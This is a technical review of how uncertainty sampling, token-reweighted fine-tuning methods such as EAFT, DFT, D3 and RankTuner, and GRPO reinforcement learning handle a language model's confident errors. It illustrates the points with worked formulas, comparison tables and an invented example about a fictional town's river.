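Liu and Li (2023) show in *Understanding Uncertainty Sampling* that training with selective labelling is equivalent, on average, to ordinary training with a different loss, which they call the equivalent loss. Its gradient is the original gradient multiplied by the weight that the selection rule gives to the example. If a two-class model trains only on examples where its confidence is below 0.95, the equivalent loss for a wrong prediction rises with confidence until it reaches 3.0 at the threshold,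 then stays flat. The ordinary loss would keep rising, to 3.9 at a confidence of 0.98 and 4.6 at 0.99. Because the equivalent loss is the same at 0.99 as at 0.95, training does not push the model to become less confident in the error.

In some versions of uncertainty sampling, the chance of labelling an example falls gradually as confidence rises, so confident errors get a few labels. If a two-class model's example is labelled with probability 1 − c, where c is the model's confidence, the average gradient from an error at 0.98 confidence is 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.02. For an error at 0.55, it is 0.45 × 0.55, or about 0.25. The less confident error has about twelve times as much influence on average, even though its gradient is smaller when both are labelled.

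All of this assumes an external label. If the model's own answer is the target instead, t is 1 for the Tesna and the gradient is 0.98 − 1 = −0.02, so training raises the Tesna's score and strengthens the error. The effect is small at 0.98 because the score can barely rise further, but at 0.55 the gradient is −0.45. Training on self-generated labels can therefore turn uncertain errors into confident ones quite quickly.

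### Why the method often works

Nobody knows whether an answer is wrong until someone labels it. In a well-calibrated model, an answer with a confidence of 0.98 is wrong only 2% of the time, so it will most likely turn out to be correct and produce a tiny gradient. Averaged over both possibilities, the size of the gradient on the leading token's score is 2c(1 − c), where c is the model's confidence. This average is 0.04 at a confidence of 0.98 and 0.50 at 0.55, so it is about thirteen times as large for the uncertain answer.

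Overconfidence reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. Mistral-7B's answers above the threshold are wrong 24.8% of the time. At that error rate, the average gradient for an answer at 0.98 confidence is about 0.26. If an answer at 0.55 confidence is wrong as often as the average answer below the threshold, its average gradient is about 0.52, only about twice as large.

Errors concentrate among low-confidence outputs in practice. In *Finding Errors Is Not Enough*, Chatterjee, Purver and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to judge whether a news article was negative, neutral or positive towards a named person or organisation. They compared the error rate on each whole test set with the rate in the least confident tenth of predictions.

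| Test set | Errors overall | Errors in the least confident 10% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AspectBench, Serbian, Bosnian and Croatian | 13.2% | 42.2% | 3.2 |
| AspectBench, Slovenian | 7.6% | 33.6% | 4.4 |
| SentiCoref, Slovenian | 20.1% | 41.7% | 2.1 |
| NewsMTSC, English | 16.5% | 45.2% | 2.7 |

Across these sets and several overlapping subsets, the least confident tenth contained 31% of the errors on average, and the least confident half contained 83%, leaving 17% in the more confident half.

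Chatterjee and colleagues used the ranking to choose which predictions to send to a second model, not to choose training examples. Their results show that finding errors is easier than fixing them. Of the 216 predictions selected from SentiCoref, 90 were wrong. Replacing all 216 with the second model's predictions corrected 24 errors but made 59 correct predictions wrong. Human labels would avoid most of that damage, but the model would still have to learn from them without losing what it already gets right.

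Theory also supports uncertainty sampling for classifiers such as logistic regression, which draws a boundary between two classes. Ordinary training on random examples reduces a smooth substitute for the error rate, because the error rate is hard to minimize directly. Mussmann and Liang proved that uncertainty sampling moves the classifier, on average, in a direction that reduces the error rate itself. The proof requires a very large pool, a smooth distribution of examples and enough regularization (a penalty on large weights).

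The intuition behind the proof is that shifting the boundary slightly changes the predictions only for examples next to it, which are the ones uncertainty sampling selects. A small sample selected this way can therefore train a better classifier than all the data. Mussmann and Liang recount that in Lewis and Gale's original experiments, a classifier trained on 999 selected examples beat one trained on all 319,463 for six of ten categories.

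An example far on the wrong side of the boundary stays wrong after any slight shift of the boundary, so it has no effect on the direction of training. The theorem guarantees progress towards a nearby low point in the error rate, but a group of confident errors can remain at that point.

The practical gains from selecting uncertain examples can be small. *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025) reports a final accuracy of 63.4% for selecting the least confident examples, against 61.9% for random selection. The best method in that comparison, BADGE, reached 64.6% by selecting examples whose gradients are both large and different from one another.

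*Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* offers the strongest evidence that confident errors are not always the best training material. Its experiments scored examples by the model's loss on the true answer, which was available during selection. This loss is high for confident errors, unlike a score based on the model's own answer. Yet selecting examples by this loss worked less well than selecting them by uncertainty. This may be because faulty labels and questions too hard for the model to learn also produce the highest losses, although the result does not establish this.

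### When random selection does better

Random selection, also called uniform sampling, gives every example the same chance of being labeled, regardless of the model's confidence. It is an inefficient way to find errors, but it can select examples from any group. If 6.1% of answers are confident errors, a random sample of 48 has a 95% chance of including at least one.

Mussmann and Liang built a small example in which this matters, with four clusters of points containing 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the data. A straight boundary can classify any three clusters correctly but not all four. Starting from a seed set of only two points, uncertainty sampling settled on one of four boundaries, each of which misclassified one cluster, so the error rate ended just above 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the seed set. Minimizing the usual smooth loss over all the data gives an error rate of 18%, so uncertainty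 sampling could do better or much worse. In the worst case, it kept labelling points near a boundary that had the largest cluster on the wrong side. Earlier researchers had called this the missed cluster effect.

Mussmann and Liang ran uncertainty sampling 3,250 times on 25 real datasets, with seed sets of different sizes. The final error rates varied widely with small seed sets and much less with large ones. For most datasets, uncertainty sampling ended with a higher average error rate than random selection at most seed sizes. These results describe error after the method stops improving, so they do not rule out faster improvement before then.

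*On the Relationship Between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling* (Mussmann and Liang, 2018) compared how many labels uncertainty sampling and random sampling needed to reach the same error rate on 21 datasets. Uncertainty sampling saved the most labels where the final classifier made few errors. Their theory for logistic regression predicts that the saving is roughly inversely proportional to the final error rate, so a task with a final error rate of 5% should benefit about ten times as much as one with 50%.

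The results in Jethava's *On weighted uncertainty sampling in active learning* (2019) fit this pattern closely. He started classifiers on 22 datasets with 100 labels each, deliberately balanced between the classes so that they misrepresented the data, and then added 900 more labels by different methods. Uncertainty sampling, which chooses the most uncertain examples, beat random selection on 15 datasets, including all 14 where accuracy exceeded 80%. Random selection did better on seven of the eight harder datasets. The largest gap was on the covtype dataset, where uncertainty sampling reached 55.4% accuracy and random selection reached 69.5%.

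Jethava also tested a compromise that selects examples at random but gives uncertain ones a higher chance. It reached 69.4% accuracy on covtype and kept much of the advantage of uncertainty sampling on the easier datasets. He argues that the compromise works because it will eventually sample from any region where the model is confidently wrong, although the experiments measured only overall accuracy.

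Random selection can also outperform uncertainty sampling for reasons unrelated to confident errors. Tifrea, Clarysse and Yang (2022), in *Uniform versus uncertainty sampling*, studied data with many measurements per example and fewer labels than measurements. In their theoretical model, only one measurement separates the classes, and the rest are noise. Examples near the true boundary have small values of the useful measurement, so a classifier trained on them puts too much weight on the noise. Random examples lie further from the boundary and show the difference between the classes more clearly.

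This happened even when Tifrea and colleagues measured uncertainty with the true boundary, which makes no errors. Across 15 real datasets, random selection often won at small budgets. Uncertainty sampling recovered with more labels, with a larger seed set, or when the researchers removed the quarter or half of the examples closest to the boundary. Fine-tuning also uses few examples relative to the number of weights, but it starts from a pretrained model, so the result may not apply to it.

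Unreliable confidence scores are another possible cause. *When Active Learning Fails* (2025) reports tests on predicting the formation energy of materials unlike those in the original training data. In tests that measured uncertainty by the disagreement within a committee of models, random selection did at least as well, for both types of model, as choosing the most uncertain materials.

There is less evidence on language models, but it supports the same conclusion. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, compared uncertainty-based selection with random selection in online DPO, a form of preference training in which the model generates new candidate answers as training goes on. They tested harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction-following, with other models as judges, and found that selecting by uncertainty gave negligible improvements over random selection. They suggest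 that the candidate answers are already so varied that a random sample provides most of the benefit with less computation. *Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs* (2025) raises a different concern, that an earlier method favouring the most uncertain tasks would use the whole budget on the hardest ones and cover the rest poorly.

### Errors that training reaches indirectly

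The floor assumes that an answer stays the same unless the model trains on that question. Language models do not work that way, because every answer depends on the same weights. Suppose the model takes one small training step on question A. The change in a score s on question B is approximately

Δs(B) ≈ −η ∇s(B) · ∇L(A)

Here η is the step size, L(A) is the loss on question A, and each ∇ lists the rates of change with respect to the weights. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If the two questions depend on different weights, the sum is near zero and B's score hardly moves, but if they depend on the same weights, B's score may move a lot, either towards the right answer or away from it.

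Spillover is therefore most likely to correct a confident error when the same faulty rule causes many other errors, some of which fall below the threshold. If a model miscounts letters in many words and is unsure about a few of them, training on those few could improve how it counts letters in all of them. Jethava's calculation relies on an extreme version of this, in which a single labelled example corrects a whole pocket of errors.

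Training on other examples can do much less to correct errors about arbitrary facts. Labels for a hundred other towns do not contain the name of Velmark's river, so training on them cannot teach it to the model. It could still make the model less sure that the river is the Tesna, or more willing to say that it does not know. Lapses, where the model gives the right answer under a different prompt, are an intermediate case. Because the model can already produce the right answer, a general change in how it responds to prompts might be enough to recover it.

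Chatterjee and colleagues found a possible case of helpful spillover. When they added neutral and positive articles to a training set and kept the negative articles fixed, the classifier's F1 score on the negative class sometimes improved. This score combines how many of the negative articles the classifier finds with how often its negative labels are right. They attribute the improvement to the wider range of people and contexts in the new articles. However, the score can also rise because the classifier stops calling neutral articles negative, and they did not separate confident errors from others. A later section describes more direct evidence from an experiment in which items left out of training became correct when training was limited to mistakes.

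Huang and colleagues' preference training is a clearer test of whether training on other questions affects confident errors. Only one of the 3,000 preference pairs overlapped with the test questions, so the rise in Mistral-7B's confident errors under standard DPO, described in the previous section, came almost entirely from training on other questions. Standard DPO raised the floor by about half between the first pass and the eighth. Accuracy also fell, so some of the additional confident errors may be on questions the model had previously answered correctly.

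With a cap on the preference gap, confident errors instead fell from 1,615 before training to 1,480 after ten passes. Accuracy stayed at 47.6% from the first pass to the tenth, which suggests that most of the lost confident errors did not become right answers and that their probability more likely fell below 0.95. Expected calibration error rose from 0.279 to 0.363 between the first pass and the tenth, so the model did not become more cautious in general.

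Such a drop in confidence would help a method that rescores the pool after every round. An error that drops from 0.96 to 0.93 is still an error, but it is now below the threshold and can be labeled in the next round. If each confident error had a 5% chance per round of falling below the threshold, independently of earlier rounds, about 40% would have done so at least once after ten rounds. The real share would probably be lower, because the errors that stay above the threshold in early rounds are likely to be the most stable ones. Falling below the threshold also doesn't guarantee a label, since an answer at 0.93 is still behind thousands of less confident answers in the queue.

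Confidence can just as easily rise, as it did in most of the post-training described in the previous section. If confidence in an uncertain error rises above the threshold before anyone labels it, selection will miss it. Huang and colleagues report totals and did not follow individual errors from one pass to the next, so their results do not show how many crossed the threshold in each direction. Any benefit also depends on re-scoring the pool. If a developer scores it only once, before fine-tuning begins, an error whose confidence later falls from 0.98 to 0.80 still never gets a label.

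## What do selective fine-tuning methods do with confident errors?

Uncertainty sampling chooses questions before anyone has labelled them, but fine-tuning datasets usually include an answer to every question. A selection method could therefore find confident errors without any new labels by comparing these answers with the model's predictions. Some methods use this comparison to prioritize confident errors, while others reduce the influence of those errors on training to almost nothing.

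### Selecting whole examples

Cai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Confidence Gold*, selected training examples using a small classifier's confidence rather than the language model's. They sorted the 52,000 instructions in the Alpaca dataset into clusters of similar instructions. They trained the classifier to predict each instruction's cluster, stopping early so that it learned the clusters only roughly, and kept about 6,000 examples on which its confidence was below 0.7. A low score for the question about Velmark's river would mean that the question fits no cluster well. The score would be the same whether the language model answered with the wrong river, the Tesna, or the right one, the Orla.

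Training on the selected examples produced better chat models. Mistral-7B scored 5.09 on MT-Bench, a conversation test, after training on them, compared with 4.31 after training on 6,000 random examples and 4.02 after training on the whole dataset. For Llama-3-8B, the scores were 4.96, 3.91 and 3.72. The results on other benchmarks are less reliable because the scores listed for random selection are identical for the two models, probably due to a copying error. These results support training on unusual instructions, but they don't show whether it corrects confident errors.

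*Uncertainty Aware Learning for Language Model Alignment* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) also took its uncertainty scores from outside the model. GPT-4 rated the uncertainty of each example, which is low for a technical question with few correct answers and high for open-ended conversation. The ratings set the amount of label smoothing, which moves part of the training target from the given token to all the others. A factual question gets little smoothing, so a wrong answer to it gets nearly the full correction, however confident the model is. A version that replaced GPT-4's ratings with a score from the trained model's own probabilities also beat standard fine-tuning, but by less.

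*D3* (2025) does use the trained model's probabilities, and it favours confident mistakes. Its difficulty score for a token is

difficulty = S(loss) × max(1 − H / (ln V)^β, 0)

The loss is −ln p for the token in the training answer, H is the entropy of the model's prediction, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The function S(u) = 2/(1 + e^(−u/α)) − 1 maps the loss to a value between 0 and 1, and α and β are adjustable constants. The table shows the score for three tokens, with α = β = 1 and V = 32,000. The first two are the confident and unsure errors from the previous section.

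| Situation | Loss | Entropy | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong token at 0.98, right token at 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.11 | 0.97 |
| Wrong token at 0.55, right token at 0.25 | 1.4 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| A hundred equally likely words, one of them in the training answer | 4.6 | 4.61 | 0.54 |

The confident error scores highest. The last token has the same loss, but its high entropy suggests that many continuations would be acceptable, so the score falls by almost half. *D3* contrasts this scoring with active learning, arguing that a pre-trained model already has extensive knowledge and that a small fine-tuning set should mainly correct confidently wrong predictions.

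A faulty training answer can also combine high loss with low entropy. *D3* therefore multiplies the average difficulty of an example by a second model's judgement of whether its answer is fluent, accurate and clear. To avoid near-duplicates, it also multiplies by the example's distance from those already chosen.

The experiments compared Llama-2-7B trained on 5% of Alpaca with the same model trained on all of it. Another language model judged the replies, and a score of 1 means as many wins as losses. The full method scored 1.27, compared with 1.08 without the difficulty score, 1.12 without the check on the answers, and 0.97 for random selection. Picking the examples with the highest loss scored only 0.19, so a preference for confident mistakes seems to need safeguards. These results do not show that fine-tuning corrected the model's false beliefs, because a "mistake" here is any departure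 from the training answer and the judge rated the general quality of replies.

### Weighting single tokens

A sentence that names Velmark's river may contain ten tokens, of which only one or two carry the fact. Token-level methods keep every example but give each token its own weight w:

loss = −Σ w(t) ln p(t)

Here p(t) is the probability the model gives to token t of the training answer. Standard fine-tuning sets every weight to 1. Li, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* that the weights in the main methods are never negative. A small weight therefore leaves the error almost uncorrected, but does not push the model towards its own wrong token.

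Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), introduced in *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), sets w(t) equal to p(t). The reasoning comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for answers it samples itself. A model that gives the training answer a probability of 0.02 produces it about once in fifty samples. Standard fine-tuning trains on that answer every time, which amounts to giving each of those rare samples a reward of 50. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes that the variance of this implied reward grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. DFT cancels this effect by multiplying by p(t).

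The drawback is that DFT learns little from labels the model considers unlikely. The gradient on the correct token's score now has size p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability for that token. This is largest at p = 0.5 and close to zero when p is very small. *GFT* (2026) applies DFT's weight only to labels below a probability threshold and gives more probable labels full weight, so it learns no more from confident errors than DFT does. *GFT* also acknowledges that a model may at first give a low probability to valid but unfamiliar tokens.

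A low label probability can mean that the model is confident in one wrong token or that it is unsure among many. If the label has a probability of 0.01, the remaining 0.99 may all belong to one wrong token or be split equally among 99 others. DFT gives the label a weight of 0.01 in both cases, but the entropy is 0.06 nats in the first and 4.6 nats in the second.

### Confident conflicts

In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) used entropy to study catastrophic forgetting, the loss of general abilities when a model trains on a specialised task. Reinforcement learning on a model's own answers causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, so they compared the training text of the two methods. In text the model had generated, tokens had either high probability or high entropy. Text from other sources also contained many "confident conflicts", tokens with low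 probability and low entropy, where the model strongly favoured a different token. In their example, a training label calls a ball a "truncated icosahedron".

A confident conflict may be a confident error by the model, as with the Tesna, a mistake in the training text, or a case where the model and the text are both acceptable, as with the ball. In the main experiments, a larger model wrote the 19,000 maths solutions used for training, and Diao and colleagues kept only those with correct answers, so outright mistakes in the text should have been rare. The conflicts they found were mostly specific names such as "Jayden", rare technical terms and noise.

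In one paper's pilot experiment, fine-tuning ignored every token that ranked in the bottom 15% for both probability and entropy. This nearly eliminated forgetting on the paper's benchmarks, and the paper concluded that these tokens, which it calls confident conflicts, are the main cause of forgetting. However, it compared this method only with standard fine-tuning, not with ignoring an equal number of other tokens.

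Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning (EAFT) replaces the cut-off with a gradual weight:

w(t) = H₂₀(t) / ln 20

H₂₀ is the entropy over the twenty most probable tokens, with a maximum of ln 20, about 3.0. Using only twenty tokens takes almost no extra memory and gives nearly the same ranking as entropy over the whole vocabulary, with a correlation of 0.999.

The next table follows one token for which the model considers only two candidates. The gradients are the sizes for the right token's score.

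| | Confident error | Unsure error |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the wrong token | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Probability of the right token | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| Gradient, standard fine-tuning | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| EAFT weight | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Gradient, EAFT | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Gradient, DFT | 0.02 | 0.25 |

Standard fine-tuning corrects the confident error almost twice as strongly as the unsure one. EAFT corrects the confident error about a quarter as strongly as the unsure one, and DFT about a thirteenth as strongly.

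These figures treat the EAFT weight as a constant in the gradient. Diao and colleagues do not specify this in their formula, but *PriFT* (2026) did so when it used EAFT as a baseline. This choice matters a great deal for confident errors because, if the gradient also passed through the weight, the model could reduce its penalty by lowering its entropy, here by becoming even more certain of the wrong token. At 0.98, the push toward the wrong token would be about 0.10, against 0.03 in the right direction, so training would strengthen the error. At 0.55, the push in the right direction would still be much larger.

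### How much forgetting does EAFT prevent?

Diao and colleagues trained three open models, two Qwen and one GLM, on maths. The general score is the average of MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), IFEval (following instructions about format) and CLUEWSC (working out what a Chinese pronoun refers to).

| Model | Score | Before training | Standard | DFT | EAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Maths | 68.3 | 69.4 | 63.5 | 69.3 |
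| Qwen3-4B | General | 81.1 | 76.5 | 78.1 | 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Maths | 43.8 | 66.5 | 55.3 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | General | 84.8 | 81.6 | 80.7 | 83.7 |
| GLM4-9B | Maths | 34.5 | 40.1 | 36.4 | 39.4 |
| GLM4-9B | General | 76.6 | 70.6 | 68.2 | 72.7 |

Standard fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-4B's general score by 4.6 points, while EAFT lowered it by only 1.0 and achieved almost the same maths score. (The three benchmark scores listed for standard fine-tuning average 76.8, which would make its loss 4.3 points.) Nearly all of EAFT's advantage came from CLUEWSC, where the score fell from 85.2 to 74.5 under standard fine-tuning and to 83.7 under EAFT. On MMLU, the two methods scored 76.5 and 76.6. The benefit was broader for GLM4-9B, whose MMLU score fell from 70.2 to 57.3 under standard fine-tuning and to 60.8 under EAFT.

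Qwen3-4B also had little to gain from the maths data, since standard fine-tuning improved it by only 1.1 points. Qwen2.5-32B is a better test of whether a model still learns the new task under EAFT. Its maths score rose by 22.7 points with standard fine-tuning and 21.7 with EAFT, and its scores on the general benchmarks fell about a third as much with EAFT as with standard fine-tuning.

The same pattern appeared outside maths. Training on medical questions lowered general scores by 4.8 points with standard fine-tuning and 1.6 with EAFT. For training on software tool use, the drops were 6.3 and 3.6 points. For every method, Diao and colleagues kept the version of the model with the best average score across the evaluation benchmarks, so all these results are somewhat optimistic.

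DFT gives confident conflicts even less influence than EAFT does, yet it caused more forgetting than standard fine-tuning in two of the three models. If confident conflicts were the main cause of forgetting, DFT should have prevented most of it. However, DFT also shifts training towards tokens that the model already favours, which may itself be harmful. The benefit of EAFT is therefore better established than the reason for it.

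### Correct knowledge and false beliefs get the same protection

The EAFT weight depends only on the model's probabilities, not on the training answer. Suppose the correct answer is a river called the Orla, and the model gives it a probability of 0.98. If a faulty training text names the Tesna instead, the weight is 0.03, which protects the model's correct answer from the bad label. If the model gives the Tesna a probability of 0.98 and the text correctly names the Orla, the weight is again 0.03, and it protects the model's error from correction.

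When a model confidently disagrees with a label, how likely the model is to be wrong depends on how reliable the model and the labels are. In Huang and colleagues' data, about 25% of the chat version of Mistral-7B's confident answers were wrong. If 2% of the labels in a factual dataset were also wrong, independently of the model's errors, the model would be wrong in more than nine out of ten confident disagreements. If a base model had 4% of its confident answers wrong and the dataset had 5% of its labels wrong, the model would be wrong in fewer than half. EAFT therefore makes more sense for a well-calibrated model and noisy data than for an overconfident model and carefully checked facts. This calculation leaves out harmless differences in wording, which may account for many of the disagreements in ordinary text.

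Selective fine-tuning methods are especially likely to give facts a low weight. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) observes that low-entropy tokens often carry factual content such as nouns and numbers, and gives this as a reason to keep them stable. That is sensible when the facts are right.

Diao and colleagues advise against using EAFT to correct outdated facts, and they warn that it can preserve the errors of a confidently wrong model. Yet their appendix presents EAFT's behavior in a similar case as an advantage. If a model becomes overconfident about a hallucination during training, they write, EAFT automatically lowers the weight of that token. When the training answer is correct, this removes most of the correction the model needs.

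Training curves for EAFT suggest that it does little to teach the model labels that conflict with its confident predictions. Under standard fine-tuning, the loss on these low-entropy conflicts fell towards zero, so the model learned the labels. Under EAFT it stayed roughly level, while the loss on high-entropy tokens fell about as fast as under standard fine-tuning. The curves do not separate conflicts in which the model was wrong from those in which it merely preferred other words.

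Another experiment indicates that some of the suppressed tokens are useful. Diao and colleagues discarded the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, this time regardless of their probability. Qwen3-4B then scored 65.6 in maths, compared with 69.3 with EAFT and 68.3 before fine-tuning. Tokens that the model already predicts correctly and confidently have tiny gradients, so discarding them has little effect, and most of the drop in score probably came from discarding conflicts. Diao and colleagues draw the same conclusion and therefore prefer a gradual weight to a cutoff.

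The benchmarks would probably not reveal an uncorrected false belief. The general tests measure what the model loses in training. If a model gives the same wrong answer to an MMLU question before and after, its score stays the same, and the error counts as preserved ability. The maths tests measure new skill but do not track particular mistakes. The medical tests come closest to revealing false beliefs because they require factual knowledge, but even standard fine-tuning raised the average only from 72.6 to 73.6, and EAFT raised it to 73.7. These gains are too small to show which method corrects more confident errors.

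A direct test would take questions that a model repeatedly gets wrong with high confidence, add the correct answers to the training data, and count how many of these errors each method corrects, while also measuring forgetting. Diao and colleagues did not run such a test, and the later comparisons with EAFT described here measure general task performance. The claim that EAFT leaves confident errors in place therefore rests on its formula, the loss curves and a warning from Diao and colleagues.

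### Giving confident mistakes more weight

Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Entropy Calibration*, argue for nearly the opposite of EAFT. A mistake at a low-entropy position, such as the result of a calculation, is often the one that matters most, whereas a filler word can have high entropy and no importance. Their method, RankTuner, compares the rank R of the correct token with the rank E that one would expect from the model's own probabilities. The weight is

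w = 2^(f(E) − f(R)), where f(x) = 1 / log₂(x + 1)

In the two-way example, the correct token ranks second in both cases. The expected rank is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 2 = 1.02 for the confident error and 1.45 for the unsure one. These ranks give weights of about 1.28 and 1.10, and the confident error gets more emphasis than it would under standard fine-tuning. If the correct token ranked twentieth and the expected rank stayed near 1, the weight would be about 1.7.

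This risks giving faulty text a high weight in training. Yu and colleagues tested that risk by inserting noise into training answers and checking which tokens each method weighted most. The most heavily weighted tenth of tokens contained 26% of the noise tokens under RankTuner, 40% when the weight depended on probability alone, and 55% when it depended on entropy alone. Entropy weighting therefore does not reliably filter out bad data, because noise often occurs where the model is uncertain. But inserted noise is easier to handle than a plausible false label. If a text gives the wrong date for an event and the model is rightly sure of the correct one, RankTuner will give the false date a high weight.

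Yu and colleagues report that their method gets better maths results than methods that use only entropy or only probability. This shows that a method can emphasize confident mistakes and still perform well on the target task. The results do not show whether the model would forget more of its other abilities.

Li and colleagues use entropy after fine-tuning instead of during it. Their method, SCALE, starts with standard fine-tuning, which applies every correction at full strength. It then freezes the resulting changes and trains small gates to lower the entropy. The gates can strengthen, weaken or reverse the changes for each token. On maths, SCALE beat DFT by 1.9 to 6.1 points across three Qwen models.

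Their analysis of a two-way choice shows that lowering the entropy increases the lead of whichever answer is already ahead. The gates therefore strengthen the helpful changes if fine-tuning has put the right answer ahead, but weaken those changes and make the error more confident if the wrong answer still leads. When the model starts with a confident error, the wrong answer may still lead after a single pass over the correct label.

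### Fine-tuning changes the confidence scores

Training also changes the scores that these methods rely on. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (April 2026) tested twelve scores with six models on three tasks: English-to-Afrikaans translation, reading comprehension and school mathematics. For each of the 216 combinations, it measured how well the score ranked good outputs above bad ones before and after supervised fine-tuning. The ranking became worse in 112 cases (43 of them statistically significant) and better in 104 (47 of them significant). Whether a score's ranking would improve or worsen could not be predicted from the original model.

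Scores could also change quickly, dropping by as much as 0.29 between one pass through the training data and the next, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is random. The score that was best after the first pass was not always the best later.

Scores based on token probability tended to become overconfident. For Llama-3.1-8B on reading comprehension, 51% of test answers gained confidence but lost quality between the first pass and the end of training, while 12% lost confidence but gained quality. The confidence of errors can therefore rise above a fixed threshold. Part of the rise may reflect familiarity, since outputs that resembled the training data had slightly higher confidence on some tasks. Scores based on agreement more often made the opposite mistake, decreasing when answers improved.

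The study also used TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Before fine-tuning, one model correctly answered that lightning can strike the same place twice, with a confidence score of 0.39. Afterwards it wrongly denied this, with a higher score of 0.70. Across models and confidence scores, the AUROC for identifying correct answers fell in 35 of 72 cases. Average token probability identified correct answers poorly both before fine-tuning (AUROC 0.40 to 0.69) and after it (0.47 to 0.64). The test set was small, so some individual changes may be due to chance.

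EAFT recalculates entropy throughout training, and *D3* can rescore its examples after each round. This keeps the scores up to date, but a low score may no longer indicate an error. To check, a developer has to label a new random sample after each round, including answers above the confidence threshold, and compare the scores with the labels.

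## What happens in reinforcement learning when every sampled answer is wrong?

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) is one of the most widely used forms of reinforcement learning for language models. A checking program usually scores the sampled answers. Under GRPO, training on a question has no direct effect on the model's answers if every sampled answer is wrong. This often happens with confident systematic errors, even though the checking program has the correct answer.

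### How GRPO turns scores into updates

For each question, GRPO samples a group of G answers, often eight, and gives each a reward r, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. It then computes an advantage for each answer:

A(i) = (r(i) − m) / s

Here m is the mean and s the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A separate term, the KL penalty, keeps the model close to a reference model, often the one it started from.

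| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer | Push on the right answer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

If all the rewards in a group are equal, each reward r(i) equals the mean m, so every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation s to avoid dividing by zero.) Researchers call this a zero-variance group. Only the KL penalty still affects the update, and it contains no information about the right answer.

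The last column of the table assumes one-token answers. If p is the probability of the right answer, each right sample changes the right answer's score in proportion to A(i)(1 − p), and each wrong sample changes it in proportion to −A(i)p. The advantages A(i) in a group sum to zero, so the terms containing p cancel, and the average push on the score equals s.

When a model is confidently wrong and gives the right answer a probability of 0.02, most groups of eight samples contain no right answer, and the push toward it averages about 0.05 over all groups. When the model is unsure and gives the right answer a probability of 0.45, the push averages 0.46. GRPO therefore corrects the confident error about a ninth as strongly as the unsure one, whereas standard fine-tuning on a correct label corrects it almost twice as strongly.

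This resembles the effect of a confidence gate, but GRPO scores answers against correct labels and ignores how confident the model is. If the correct river is the Orla, and a model answers "the Tesna" seven times and "the Orla" once, the correct answer gets an advantage of +2.65, whereas a confidence gate might have excluded the question. GRPO also treats eight answers of "the Tesna" the same as eight different wrong rivers, because all the rewards are zero in both cases.

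### How often is every answer wrong?

If each sample has an independent probability p of being right, the chance that all G samples are wrong is (1 − p)^G.

| Probability of a right answer | All 8 samples wrong | All 64 samples wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0008 | 99.4% | 95% |
| 0.02 | 85% | 27% |
| 0.12 | 36% | 0.03% |
| 0.45 | 0.8% | almost never |

The first row comes from *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, in which Hou (2026) trained a model with a billion weights on grade-school maths problems. Without worked examples in the prompt, the model answered 0.08% of questions correctly, or about one in 1,319. Hou calculated that 200 training steps would produce 6,400 groups, of which only about 40 would contain a right answer. Many of the outputs were repeated questions or fragments of web code, so these were not confident errors. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised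 accuracy to 18.3%, and training then worked.

At an average success rate of 18.3%, the formula predicts that 80% of groups will contain both right and wrong answers. In Hou's two main runs, only 72% and 44% of groups in the first batch did. Differences in success rate between questions may explain part of the gap. If half the questions had a success rate of 36.6% and the other half zero, the average would still be 18.3%, but at least half the groups would be all wrong.

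The third row uses the success rate that Huang and colleagues found when they resampled Mistral-7B's confident errors at a temperature of 1.0. At that rate, at least 36% of groups of eight answers would be all wrong, and probably more, because the right answers are likely to cluster on some of the questions. GRPO should therefore still get an occasional right answer to reinforce on many of these questions, but hardly ever on those where the error is most stable.

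Zero-variance groups are common. *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports them at 58.8% of 16,882 training steps in a standard GRPO run on MATH, a set of competition problems. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. These figures include groups in which every answer was right, which become more common as a model improves. *Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 35% of questions had no correct sample during training of models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights.

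### Do all-wrong groups hold models back?

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained a model only on zero-variance problems. These were 190 MATH problems on which a small Qwen model was either right in all 512 samples or wrong in all 512. The advantages vanished, as the formula implies, and the KL penalty dominated the updates. This confirms the mechanism but does not show how many of the problems were confident errors, because the set mixes solved problems with unsolved ones and the wrong answers may have varied from sample to sample.

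Zhang and colleagues tested whether all-wrong groups are associated with worse results. They compared a stronger and a weaker version of GRPO at several points in training, dividing each version's test score by the better of the two. This relative score was strongly correlated (−0.86) with the share of problems that had no correct sample. The correlation is weak evidence that all-wrong groups cause lower scores, because a model that is worse at maths will both score lower and fail more problems completely.

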